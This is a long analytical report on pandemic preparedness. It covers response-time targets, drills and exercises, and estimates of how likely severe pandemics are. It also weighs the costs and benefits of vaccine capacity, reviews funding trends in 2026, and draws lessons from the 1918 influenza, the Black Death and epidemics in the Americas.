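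The 7-1-7 Alliance concludes that countries improve by studying their own responses. This is plausible, but the alliance promotes the 7-1-7 target and supported the studies. The studies also don't include similar countries that did not adopt the target, so they can't show that it caused any improvement.

An Ebola outbreak in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a fast response kept case numbers low. By 22 August the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 5,514 confirmed cases and neighbouring Uganda had 20, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). Uganda uses the 7-1-7 target and has since reviewed its own response times (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, 2026). But Uganda has also dealt with several earlier Ebola outbreaks, and Ituri, the Congolese province at the centre of this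 one, has suffered years of armed conflict.

For a fast pandemic, 15 days is a minimum standard. Infections that double every 3.5 days would increase about twentyfold in that time if nothing slowed them.

### Whether exercises improve performance

Little research supports the claim by Robert Kadlec, who directed Crimson Contagion, that participants' commitment "will translate into lives saved when we encounter a severe pandemic". In 2004 Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of disaster training for hospital staff and found the evidence too weak to say whether the training worked. A 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues found benefits from health emergency exercises, but much of the evidence was participants' own accounts of their knowledge and confidence. People who have just spent days on an exercise are likely to call it useful, and few studies compared them with people who had not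 taken part.

The evidence is firmer for reviewing performance in small teams. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples in 2013 and found that teams and individuals who held structured debriefings performed about 25% better than those who did not. A surgical team can apply the lessons of a debriefing the next day, but a ministry may not face another pandemic for decades, and by then most of the people who took part in the review will have left.

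One national exercise seems to have helped. On 17 December 2019, South Korean health officials worked through a hypothetical case in which a family returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia. Reuters reported that when real cases appeared weeks later, the officials used the method they had worked out in the exercise for finding the cause. The participants had the authority to act and needed it almost immediately. South Korea had also spent years on reforms after MERS, so the exercise can't explain much of its low death toll.

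Unannounced drills give better information than questionnaires because they measure what staff do. CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action* describes 73 such drills, held between January and June 2026, in which actors posing as patients with possible bird flu visited 69 American emergency departments, urgent care centres and clinics. Staff screened for symptoms 93% of the time but asked about exposure to bird flu only 10% of the time. They both masked and isolated the patient in 60% of drills, and wore all the recommended protective equipment in 25%.

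If three infected travellers each went to a different one of these facilities, there would be about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) that staff would mask and isolate at least one of them, but only a 22% chance (0.6³) that they would mask and isolate all three. A health system can therefore be poor at containing an outbreak even if it is quite good at finding one.

In earlier drills in New York City, staff masked and isolated patients 78% of the time, though 39% of the 49 hospitals failed at least one drill, according to *'Mystery drills' reveal ER care standard*. Those drills covered only hospital emergency departments and simulated measles or MERS, so the comparison doesn't show that performance has declined.

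Drills like these could test whether exercises work. Researchers would randomly assign half the hospitals in a trial to hold an exercise this year and half next year. Six months after the first exercises, actors would visit every hospital without warning, and observers who didn't know which hospitals had trained would score the staff against a checklist written in advance. If an exercise raised the share of patients whom staff mask and isolate from 60% to 80%, about 80 hospitals in each group would usually be enough to detect the improvement. That is roughly twice the size of the 2026 study, so it is affordable. Health ministries could run a similar trial with districts and compare their 7-1-7 times in real outbreaks.

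Randomised trials can't include enough national governments to be useful, but governments can set themselves harder tests. Before an exercise, a government could publish the results it would count as failure. Afterwards, it could give each recommendation an owner and a deadline, then rerun the parts that failed without telling staff the date. Some commitments can be tested without a simulated emergency. For example, an unannounced order for a week's supply of aprons would have tested Britain's just-in-time contracts better than the six-monthly checks did.

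## The odds of a severe pandemic and the value of preparing

Exercises, stockpiles and spare vaccine factories cost money every year and may not be needed for decades. Whether they are worth paying for depends on how likely a severe pandemic is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the preparations would prevent. The odds are hard to estimate because very large pandemics are rare.

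### Four centuries of epidemics

A town that floods every few years can estimate its risk by counting past floods. For rarer events, statisticians count the small and medium ones, work out how quickly events become less common as they get larger, and extend that trend to sizes with few or no examples. This works only if the largest events follow the same pattern as the smaller ones.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues applied this method to a list of 476 epidemics since 1600. They fitted their curve to the 395 that occurred by 1945, before modern drugs and vaccines changed how epidemics ended. They had both a death toll and a duration for 182 of these. They measured intensity as deaths per year for every 1,000 people in the world. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 if it killed 32 million people.

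The chance of an epidemic falls slowly as its intensity rises, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. Among large epidemics, one that is ten times as intense is only about five times as rare (10^0.71 ≈ 5). Extreme human heights become rare much faster, since many people are 1.8 metres tall and nobody is twice that.

The researchers calculated yearly odds by combining the curve with the number of new epidemics in recent years. On their curve, about 1 epidemic in 285 is as intense as the one in 1918. Seven of the 20 years to 2019 had a new epidemic, a rate of 0.35 a year, so an epidemic of that intensity would occur roughly once in 800 years (285 ÷ 0.35).

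Marani and colleagues originally published a figure of 400 years, which people still quote. The journal printed a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the corrected article gives 879 years, with a range from 730 to 1,081. The difference is important over a human lifetime. If an event happens on average once in T years, the chance of at least one in n years is:

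chance = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ T)ⁿ

An event that recurs every 400 years on average has about a 12% chance of happening in the next 50 years. If the average interval is 879 years, the chance is 5.5%.

The published range is too narrow because it reflects only errors in the historical death tolls. The rate of new epidemics matters more, and it has varied ninefold over the centuries. The researchers think environmental change could make new epidemics three times as common, in which case a pandemic as intense as 1918's would recur every 292 years on average.

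### Simulated pandemics

The other main method is to simulate pandemics that have not happened. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues drew the properties of each outbreak at random from plausible ranges. They then simulated its spread through a model of the world's population and travel, allowing for medical care and control measures. Repeating this gave them 100,000 simulated versions of the next year. Insurers use similar models for earthquakes and hurricanes.

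These simulations produce much higher odds. The table assumes that the yearly chance stays constant.

| Event | Estimate from | Chance in a year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many deaths as COVID-19 | Madhav and colleagues | 2 to 3% | 64 to 78% |
| As intense as COVID-19 | Marani and colleagues | 0.8% | 32% |
| As intense as 1918 | Marani and colleagues | 0.11% | 5.5% |
| As intense as 1918, with three times as many new epidemics | Marani and colleagues | 0.34% | 16% |

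The Center for Global Development, describing the same modelling, gives a 4.2% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills about 10 million people.

The gap between the two methods is wider than the table shows. Marani and colleagues measured COVID-19 by official death counts, which were far too low. With WHO's estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, their curve would put a pandemic this severe at once in 250 years or rarer, compared with once in 33 to 50 years in the simulations.

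Among fast-moving pandemics since 1900, only the 1918 influenza killed at least as large a share of humanity as COVID-19 did. Counting both gives a rate of about 1.6% a year, which is closer to the simulations' estimate, but two events are too few to settle the matter. Both methods also leave out HIV, which has killed more than 40 million people over four decades.

Simulations can include modern air travel and medicine, unlike a historical record that ends in 1945. But their results depend on many uncertain assumptions, and Madhav and colleagues say their model may fail for the worst pandemics. People might cut their contacts far more than the model assumes, or society might collapse.

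### Why averages mislead

Madhav and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year. Most years would have few or no deaths, while a few would have tens of millions.

When pandemic deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, even a long record gives a poor estimate of the average. Suppose a pandemic that kills 100 million people has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. The true average is 500,000 deaths a year. A 50-year record has a 78% chance of containing no such pandemic, which would give an estimate of zero. A record with one such pandemic would give an estimate of 2 million deaths a year.

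Cirillo and Taleb made a stronger version of this point in 2020, after studying 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years. They found that the distribution of deaths has a tail so heavy that its average is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum death toll. The curve that Marani and colleagues fitted has the same property. Each tenfold step up in intensity is a fifth as likely but kills ten times as many people, so it adds about twice as many expected deaths as the step below. The total number of expected deaths therefore depends mostly on where the analyst cuts off the curve, in a range with no data.

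The curve must stop somewhere, since a pandemic can't kill more people than exist. It may well bend downwards long before that, because people avoid each other when many are dying and survivors become immune. But nobody knows where it bends, so planning only for the average is unwise.

### Laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks

The historical curve covers only natural epidemics. Madhav and colleagues left out accidental and deliberate releases because modelling them would require information on laboratories' safety practices and on terrorists' abilities and plans. An accidental release may already have caused one pandemic, in 1977. The influenza virus that spread that year was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

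Past epidemics are a poor guide to the risk from engineered pathogens, because such pathogens are new. Someone designing a weapon could also aim for a combination of deadliness and spread that is rare in nature.

Analysts can try to estimate the odds of a pandemic from the probability of each step that leads to one. Suppose 50 laboratories work with viruses that could cause a pandemic. If each has a 0.1% chance of an escape in a year, and 1% of escapes lead to a pandemic, the yearly risk is 0.05%. If those two figures are instead 1% and 30%, the risk is about 15%. Experts could defend numbers across most of both ranges, so analysts can use the method to identify what to measure but can't yet produce a useful forecast with it.

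The remaining way to estimate the odds is to ask people who know the subject. At an Oxford conference in 2008, the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction by then. For natural pandemics, the median estimates were 5% and 0.05%.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, biosecurity experts gave a median 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term questions, said 0.8%. The two groups differed a hundredfold on extinction, with experts at 1% and superforecasters at 0.01%, even after months of exchanging arguments.

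In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a test showed that it had already done so in 2025.

As that mistake illustrates, the main weakness of expert estimates is that experts rarely find out how wrong they are. People who choose to work on biosecurity are also likely to be more worried than others. But leaving engineered pandemics out of the calculation treats their probability as zero, which is certainly too low.

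### The cost-benefit calculation

The basic calculation for any preparation is:

net benefit per year = (yearly probability × loss × share of loss avoided) − yearly cost

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, applied this reasoning to vaccine factories, using the corrected curve from Marani and colleagues. They valued each death at $1.3 million, a global estimate based on how much people will give up to reduce their risk of dying. They estimated lost economic output by fitting a line to five epidemics from 1918 to COVID-19, and assumed that lost schooling rises in step with lost output.

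Multiplying the loss at each level of severity by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $712 billion a year. Deaths account for $519 billion, lost output for $112 billion and lost schooling for $81 billion.

Their proposed programme would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year after that. It would let the world vaccinate 70% of its people within six months of a vaccine being ready to produce. At an interest rate of 4%, the initial $60 billion is equivalent to $2.4 billion a year, so the whole programme costs $7.4 billion a year. If it avoided 10% of the expected loss of $712 billion a year, the net benefit would be about $64 billion a year. It would break even if it avoided just over 1% of the loss.

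Glennerster and colleagues' full model is more conservative. It counts only the next pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19, and the expected cost of that pandemic is $8.4 trillion in today's terms. The model assumes that, without the programme, governments would still build factories as fast as they could once the pandemic began. Having the factories ready would complete the vaccination campaign about seven months earlier and avoid another $539 billion of losses, or 6.4% of the expected cost. This would cost an extra $35 billion, for a net gain of $504 billion.

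The gain varies a great deal with the assumptions, but it remains positive:

| Assumption changed | Net gain over waiting |
|---|---|
| None | $504 billion |
| Vaccines could prevent 30% of the harm, instead of 50% | $288 billion |
| Vaccines could prevent 70% of the harm | $719 billion |
| Discount rate of 2%, instead of 4% | $1,045 billion |
| Discount rate of 6% | $328 billion |
| Pandemics half as likely | $293 billion |
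| No limit on how severe a pandemic can be | $1,255 billion |

The discount rate is how much less a future loss counts for each year of delay. A loss of $100 in 50 years counts as $14 today at a rate of 4%, and as $37 at 2%. Economists disagree about the right rate, and the choice matters because the next severe pandemic may be decades away.

Some of the inputs are weak. The estimate of economic losses relies on only five epidemics, and the estimate of factory costs comes partly from news reports and interviews with industry experts. The model also assumes that drug companies would rent the idle factories between pandemics, and that the rent would cover 70% of the yearly cost. But even if the extra cost were ten times higher, at $350 billion, the programme's benefits would still exceed its costs. Glennerster and colleagues found that the odds of a pandemic would have to be 20 times lower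 to reverse this result.

They may even have understated the benefit. Their figure for deaths corresponds to about 240,000 expected deaths a year at today's population and incomes, a tenth of the number in Madhav and colleagues' simulations. Other estimates fall between the two, including one of 720,000 deaths a year from pandemic influenza alone, which Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*.

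The calculation's positive net benefit shows that doing nothing is expensive, but it doesn't make vaccine factories the best use of the money. Malaria nets or better hospital ventilation might save more lives per dollar.

### How much the worst pandemics matter

The estimate of $712 billion assumes that no pandemic can kill more than 17.8 people per 1,000 in a year, which is the death rate of the 1918 flu if it killed 100 million people. Without that limit, the expected loss more than doubles to $1,486 billion a year, almost entirely because of additional deaths. Pandemics above the limit would then account for more than half of all expected deaths, although one would occur only about every 1,800 years on average.

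This gives governments a strong reason to prepare for pandemics far worse than COVID-19. But the model assumes that vaccines would prevent the same share of harm however deadly the pandemic was. Since an extreme pandemic could disrupt vaccine production, the estimated gain of $1,255 billion is probably too high unless governments also find ways to keep essential workers safe.

### The argument from extinction

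Millett and Snyder-Beattie took this reasoning to its limit in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). A pandemic that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing. They assumed that humanity could otherwise last for another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at any time, which adds up to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. They also assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut the risk of extinction this century by 1% of its value, for example from 1% to 0.99%. The cost of each year of life saved is then:

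cost = $250 billion ÷ (chance of extinction × 0.01 × 1.6 × 10¹⁶)

If the chance of extinction is one in a million, saving a year of life costs about $1,600, far less than rich countries pay for many medical treatments. If the chance is 2%, as in the Oxford survey, it costs eight cents.

The 1% reduction is a guess, and much of the money might go to measures that would not help in a pandemic severe enough to threaten extinction. It is also hard for a disease to cause human extinction, because it would have to reach every island and remote settlement and kill even people with unusual resistance. Disease has wiped out entire species, including many frog species, but mostly ones that lived in small areas.

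The most important disagreement is over how much to value the distant future. If a year of life counts for 2% less with each year of delay, all future years of life together count for only as much as 50 years of life for the present population. At a one in a million risk, this raises the cost per year of life from $1,600 to $50 million. Those who reject this discounting reply that it is hard to justify valuing someone born in 200 years at a fiftieth of someone alive today.

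That reply is convincing if the only difference is the date of birth, but another reason to discount is that humanity may not survive its other dangers. If those carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the expected future is about 1,000 years instead of 1.6 million, and the cost is $2.5 million per year of life. If the risk of extinction from pandemics were 0.1%, the cost would be $2,500, so the conclusion depends heavily on that risk, which nobody knows.

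Some philosophers also distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number, since it could justify almost any project that claims to reduce the risk slightly. The argument is a good reason to pay extra attention to the worst pandemics, but governments don't need it to justify today's modest spending, because the case for vaccine factories holds without counting future generations.

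### Why spending falls after a crisis

Madhav and colleagues describe a pattern of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an emergency and lose interest soon afterwards. The neglect began quickly after COVID-19. At the peak, factories made 580 million doses of mRNA vaccine a month, a rate at which vaccinating 70% of the world would take more than a year and a half. By 2022 manufacturers were already closing some of that capacity.

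Neglecting preparedness makes sense for individual politicians. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, the chance of one during a four-year term is about 8%. In the other 92% of terms, voters see the cost of preparing and no benefit. In a 2009 study of American elections, Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

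Companies have too little reason to maintain enough spare vaccine capacity. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to make one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. Governments are also under pressure to keep prices low in a pandemic, so a company that kept a factory ready for 20 years could not expect to earn much of that value.

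Countries also benefit from each other's preparations, which tempts them to wait for others to pay. This can't fully explain the underinvestment, because governments seem to be neglecting investments that would pay off even if no other country joined in. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion from a programme covering only itself, and that Brazil would gain $15 billion from its own.

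### Funding in 2026

International health aid fell by 12% in 2025, to its lowest level since 2012, and by another 5% in 2026, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). Britain made the largest cut in 2026, $891 million (37%), and the United States cut $668 million (8%). Regional development banks increased their health funding by 32%, and 49 of 54 African countries raised their own health spending, but these increases did not make up for the losses. In low-income countries, total health spending per person has fallen by about 3% a year since 2024.

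These figures cover all health aid, of which pandemic preparedness is a small part, but clinics and laboratories that lose aid for other diseases also become worse at detecting outbreaks. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. The World Bank and WHO had estimated that these countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad.

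Besides cutting its mRNA projects, the United States has reduced preparedness at home. In March 2025 its health department moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments, though a court blocked the cuts in states that sued. The president's 2026 budget request proposed ending the Hospital Preparedness Program, which costs about $240 million a year.

Diplomacy has raised little money for preparedness. The United Nations held a meeting on pandemics in September 2026, but the United States and the European Union declined to join its non-binding declaration (deHahn, *What about pandemic preparedness?*, 2026). Supporters of the declaration say that an "overwhelming majority" of countries adopted it in October (allAfrica, *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration*, 2026). The Pandemic Agreement still lacks its annex.

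Some health officials and drug companies now want governments to pay for preparedness as national defence. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, reports on a discussion of the idea in Berlin, co-hosted by the drug industry's international federation. The federation's head, David Reddy, warned that drug-resistant infections could kill 39 million people between 2025 and 2050, which he said "outstrips pandemics". That is about 1.5 million deaths a year, which is more than the historical curve predicts for pandemics but fewer than the simulations predict.

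Funding for pandemic preparedness might survive the years between pandemics better in defence budgets than in health budgets, because defence ministries are used to paying for equipment they hope never to use. However, the drug industry would profit from the change, and a defence ministry would probably favour vaccines for its own citizens over laboratories in poor countries, even though early warnings from those laboratories could protect everyone.

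## What the deadliest past epidemics show

Estimates of the odds of a severe pandemic don't show what one would do to a society. COVID-19 is a limited guide, because it killed only about 0.2% of the world's population in 2020 and 2021. The influenza of 1918, the Black Death and the epidemics in the Americas after 1492 all killed a far larger share. Most, but not all, of the societies involved survived.

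### The influenza of 1918

Estimates of the 1918 influenza pandemic's worldwide death toll range from 15 million to 100 million (van Doren, Steele and colleagues, 2025, *Body Size and Risk of Death During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*). The usual figure has risen from 21.5 million in the 1920s to about 50 million in recent work (*Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*). The range is wide because much of the world kept poor death records. Estimates from Japan's death registers range from 257,000 to 481,000, but Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts and found a loss of about 2 million people. Some of that gap may be births that never happened rather than deaths. About 1.8 billion people were alive at the time, so the pandemic killed between 0.8% and 5.6% of humanity, roughly 4 to 30 times the share that COVID-19 killed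 in its first two years.

Influenza usually kills infants and old people. In 1918 it also killed many healthy adults aged 18 to 44, the people who did most of the work and raised the children. Life expectancy in the United States fell by 12 years (Humphreys, 2018, *The influenza of 1918*). Why so many young adults died is still unsettled. Shanks and Brundage (2012), in *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, suggest that earlier exposure to influenza had primed their immune systems to react in a way that made them vulnerable to bacterial pneumonia.

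Illness and fear kept many people away from work. In October 1918 Philadelphia's telephone company told customers that more than 800 operators, 27% of its force, were absent, and asked them to make only essential calls. But the United States as a whole kept running and had only a short, moderate recession. One reason is that most workers were not ill at the same time. The average share of people ill during a wave is roughly:

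share ill at once = share who fall ill × days of illness ÷ days the wave lasts

If 30% of a city falls ill over 40 days, each person for 10 days, an average of 7.5% of the city is ill at any one time. The peak is higher, and other people stay home out of fear or to look after relatives, but most of the workforce is still available.

Doctors had no drug that worked against the influenza virus, so the best treatment was to keep patients warm, fed and supplied with water. *A Ghostly Aside* (Chafe, 2023) quotes a description of this basic care as "the only truly effective treatment". Nobody ran a trial of nursing care, so its effect on survival is uncertain, but patients too feverish to fetch water clearly needed someone to bring it. Nurses were scarce because the war had taken many of them overseas. In St John's, Newfoundland, officials appealed for volunteers in the newspapers. One volunteer,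 Ethel Dickinson, caught influenza at a temporary hospital and died two days later.

### American cities that acted early

During the 1918 influenza pandemic, many American cities closed schools, theatres and churches and banned gatherings, though few closed ordinary businesses. Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, compared 46 of these cities. The faster and stricter group introduced their first measure about a day and a half after the death rate reached twice its normal level, while the others took about 12 days. Deaths in the first group were about 50% lower in the worst week and 24 to 34% lower in total up to late February 1919. Speed alone had a much weaker link with deaths. Cities seem to have needed both to act early and to keep the measures going.

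Temporary measures can reduce the total even without a vaccine, because an uncontrolled epidemic infects more people than herd immunity requires. If R is 2 and everyone is equally susceptible, new infections start to fall once half the population is immune. By then so many people are infectious that the epidemic goes on to infect about 80% of the population. Perfectly timed restrictions could stop it just above 50%, reducing infections by up to 37%. The estimate of 34% is close to that limit, which is a reason to suspect it is somewhat too high.

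The main problem with the comparison is that influenza spread from east to west, so western cities had more warning, and the virus may have weakened by the time it reached them. Residents who had read about Boston may also have become careful without being ordered to. Correia and colleagues adjusted for each city's longitude, poverty and air pollution, and the results held. But 46 cities are too few to rule out every other explanation.

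Other researchers doubt that the measures saved many lives. Barro (2022), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, also found a lower peak but no clear effect on total deaths, perhaps because each type of measure lasted only about a month. Chapelle (2021), in *The medium term impact of non pharmaceutical interventions*, found more deaths in later years in cities with intense measures, possibly because fewer people there had become immune. Correia and colleagues' count stops in February 1919, so it would miss those deaths. *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* suggests that, because influenza spread so quickly, the measures may have worked mainly by protecting patients from the bacteria that caused fatal pneumonia. If so, they might do less against a virus that kills by itself.

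The lower peak is the best-supported result, and it is valuable when nurses are scarce. Strict cities also had no more business disruption than lenient ones, probably because sick workers and frightened customers stayed home anyway. Correia and colleagues warn against applying this to COVID-19, since the closures of 1918 were milder and the economy has changed.

### Okak and the villages of Alaska

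On 4 November 1918 the supply ship *Harmony* brought influenza to Okak, an Inuit settlement on the coast of Labrador. By the end of December the disease had killed 204 of the 263 residents, including every adult man, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1918 Spanish Flu*. The survivors burned the houses and moved away. At Hebron, the ship's previous stop, 86 of 100 residents died. Palmer, Sattenspiel and Cassidy calculated that the death rate in Newfoundland and Labrador as a whole was only about 0.5%.

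So many people fell ill at once that "nobody could take care of anybody else", says the historian Anne Budgell in The Independent's *NL's Last Great Pandemic*. Some died of thirst, and others froze because they couldn't put wood in the stove. There are similar accounts from Alaska, where 72 of the 80 residents of Brevig Mission died in five days, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1918–19*. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Alaska* quotes a schoolteacher who reported 750 deaths in her area and thought that about a quarter of the dead had frozen before help arrived. Others starved later because they had been too ill to hunt.

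These accounts describe a threshold effect. Suppose each healthy person in a village of 100 can bring water, food and fuel to four sick people, and the disease kills 5% of patients who have this care and 30% of those who don't.

| People ill at once | Healthy carers | Patients without care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 90 | 10 | 50 | 17 |
| 98 | 2 | 90 | 27 |

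As the number of patients rises from 60 to 80, deaths rise in proportion. Above 80, each new patient also means one fewer carer, and deaths rise more than sixfold while the number of patients rises by less than a quarter. More generally, if each healthy person can look after k patients, there are too few carers when the share of people who are ill exceeds k ÷ (k + 1).

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the stories suggest. Budgell told National Observer that when she and a colleague interviewed survivors from Labrador in 1979, the youngest was 66, so some were describing early childhood. The teacher's estimate was a guess, and even if she was right, three-quarters of the deaths she reported had another cause, though thirst may explain some of them.

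Low immunity is the main rival explanation. OsloMet's *New research sheds light on mortality rate disparities in Alaska* describes a study of death certificates by Sattenspiel, Mamelund and colleagues, which found that Alaska Natives died at eight times the rate of settlers in equally remote places with similar access to care. Old people made up a large share of the Native deaths, whereas in cities many old people seem to have had some protection from earlier influenza. The settlers probably arrived with such protection, but most were also men in their 20s to 40s, and more than half left for the winter. In Labrador, tuberculosis, poor housing and a changed diet had already weakened many Inuit.

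Influenza doesn't always kill most of a community, even when almost everyone falls ill. *The 1919–21 influenza pandemic in Greenland* (Ingholt, Simonsen and colleagues, 2024) estimates from burial records that the pandemic killed 5.2% of Greenland's population over three years. In the Aasiaat district, a medical officer reported that almost everyone fell ill and that the trading station stood empty, but excess deaths there in 1919 came to about 3% of the population. Greenlanders may have had more immunity because of their regular contact with European ships, and Ingholt and colleagues also suggest differences in diet and genes. The season may have mattered too, because influenza reached Aasiaat in July, when people too ill to light a stove were in much less danger from the cold than in Alaska in November.

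Low immunity can also lead to a lack of care, because a population without immunity is more likely to fall ill all at once, leaving few people well enough to look after the sick. The lack of care very probably caused many deaths in Labrador and Alaska, but nobody can say what share.

Some Alaskan communities avoided the problem by keeping the virus out, as American Samoa did. Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund (2025), in *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*, found eight that restricted travel or quarantined arrivals, some with armed guards on the trails, and had no influenza deaths in the first wave. Several Native villages also quarantined themselves successfully. Nome released the passengers of its last steamship after three days because none had symptoms, and then lost 334 people, 8.5% of its population. The study covers only places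 with surviving records, and rough country with little snow also made travel difficult that autumn. Even so, Nome's experience shows the danger of relying on symptoms to decide when to end a quarantine.

### The Black Death

Plague reached Europe in 1347 and killed perhaps a third to a half of its people within about five years, though the toll varied by region. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, examined pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands. If half the farmers in a region died, its crop pollen should have fallen as fields turned back into scrub and forest. They found such a fall in some regions and little or no change in others. Pollen is an indirect measure of deaths, though, since survivors may have kept farming the same land.

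Much of ordinary government continued in England. Manorial courts met and recorded which heirs took over the holdings of the dead, and bishops appointed new priests. In June 1349, with plague still spreading, the king's council tried to hold wages at their old level. Parliament did not meet that year, but England was fighting in France again within a few years. Order failed badly elsewhere, and in Strasbourg and many other towns people blamed Jews for the disease and murdered them.

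Historians disagree about the recovery partly because they measure different things. Plague kept coming back, and England's population took more than 250 years to return to its earlier level, reaching it in the seventeenth century at the earliest. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama found that European cities regained their populations in about two centuries on average, with large differences between cities. But labourers' wages bought far more in the fifteenth century than before the plague, so the average survivor's descendants were better off.

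Historians also disagree about Egypt. Stuart Borsch argues that it did much worse than England because its farming depended on a network of canals and dykes, while an English field needed only a farmer and some animals. In his account, too few Egyptians remained to maintain the network, so land went out of use and output fell by more than the population did. Other economic historians read the Egyptian wage records more favourably. If Borsch is right, the difference matters for modern societies, which also depend on working networks.

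### The Americas after 1492

By many estimates, Indigenous populations in the Americas fell by around 90% in the century or more after Europeans arrived, though the starting population is uncertain. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes two explanations. The "virgin soil" hypothesis attributes the decline to diseases to which Indigenous people had no resistance, while the "Black Legend" hypothesis gives more weight to war, killing, lost infrastructure and falling births.

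Hispaniola provides some evidence for the second. Spanish officials counted about 60,000 Indigenous people there in 1508 and 26,000 in 1514. Most historians date the first well-documented smallpox epidemic on the island to 1518, so forced labour in the gold mines, hunger and violence probably caused much of the earlier decline. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* dates smallpox's arrival to 1507, which would weaken this argument, and other diseases may have spread unrecorded.

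Smallpox struck Mexico before the conquest was complete. The same review estimates that it killed 5 to 8 million of 25 million people within six months in 1520. The 25 million figure is a high estimate of the population, but the epidemic was clearly enormous. In accounts collected by the friar Bernardino de Sahagún, Indigenous witnesses described people starving in bed because everyone else was too sick to feed them, much as happened in Labrador four centuries later.

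Smallpox killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac and many soldiers, and the capital fell to a siege in 1521. Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state allied with the Spanish, lost a ruler to the same epidemic but kept its Indigenous government for generations. This suggests that a state could survive the epidemic itself, though Tlaxcala also benefited from Spanish protection.

Conquest made later epidemics in the Americas worse. Colonial rulers moved people into crowded settlements, demanded labour and tribute, and took workers away from families who needed food and care. Colonists also took much of the land, so survivors had far less chance to recover than English peasants after the Black Death, who had more land each.

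### Which lessons apply to a deadlier pandemic

| Lesson from the past | Would it hold in a deadlier pandemic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Act early and keep measures going | Very probably | Infections double whatever share of patients die |
| Provide basic nursing | Probably | Patients need water, food and warmth, but carers need protection |
| Avoid everyone falling ill at once | Very probably | Care and essential work both need healthy people |
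| Seal off uninfected places | Partly | Few modern towns can go months without deliveries |
| Expect most people to keep working | Doubtful | The personal risk could be many times higher |
| Put hospitals at the centre of the response | Doubtful | They would fill early and could spread the disease |
| Expect survivors to take over what the dead leave | Doubtful | A field is easier to take over than a power station |

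In 1918 doctors and nurses generally showed great dedication, according to *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics*. But influenza killed only about 2 to 3% of the people who fell ill, so a nurse with a 30% chance of catching it had a risk of death below 1%. If the disease killed 30% of patients, the same nurse's risk would be 9%. Many reasonable people would then stay home, though the experience of 1918 can't show how many.

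Past epidemics also give little reason to rely on hospitals. Families and neighbours did most of the nursing in 1918, and medieval hospitals could not cure plague. Modern hospitals can do much more for each patient, but they can treat only a small fraction of the population at once. In a very large pandemic, teaching households to give fluids safely might save more people than adding intensive care beds.

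### Whether past survival is reassuring

Some people argue that modern societies would survive a terrible pandemic because poorer and more ignorant ones survived the Black Death. That survival is good evidence against human extinction from a natural disease. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated in 2019 that if natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving for 200,000 years. The argument from past survival is somewhat weakened because nobody would be alive to record an extinction, and it does not apply to engineered diseases.

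Humanity can survive an epidemic even when a particular society does not. Okak ceased to exist, and the Aztec state fell. Looking only at the societies that survived would make epidemics seem less dangerous than they were.

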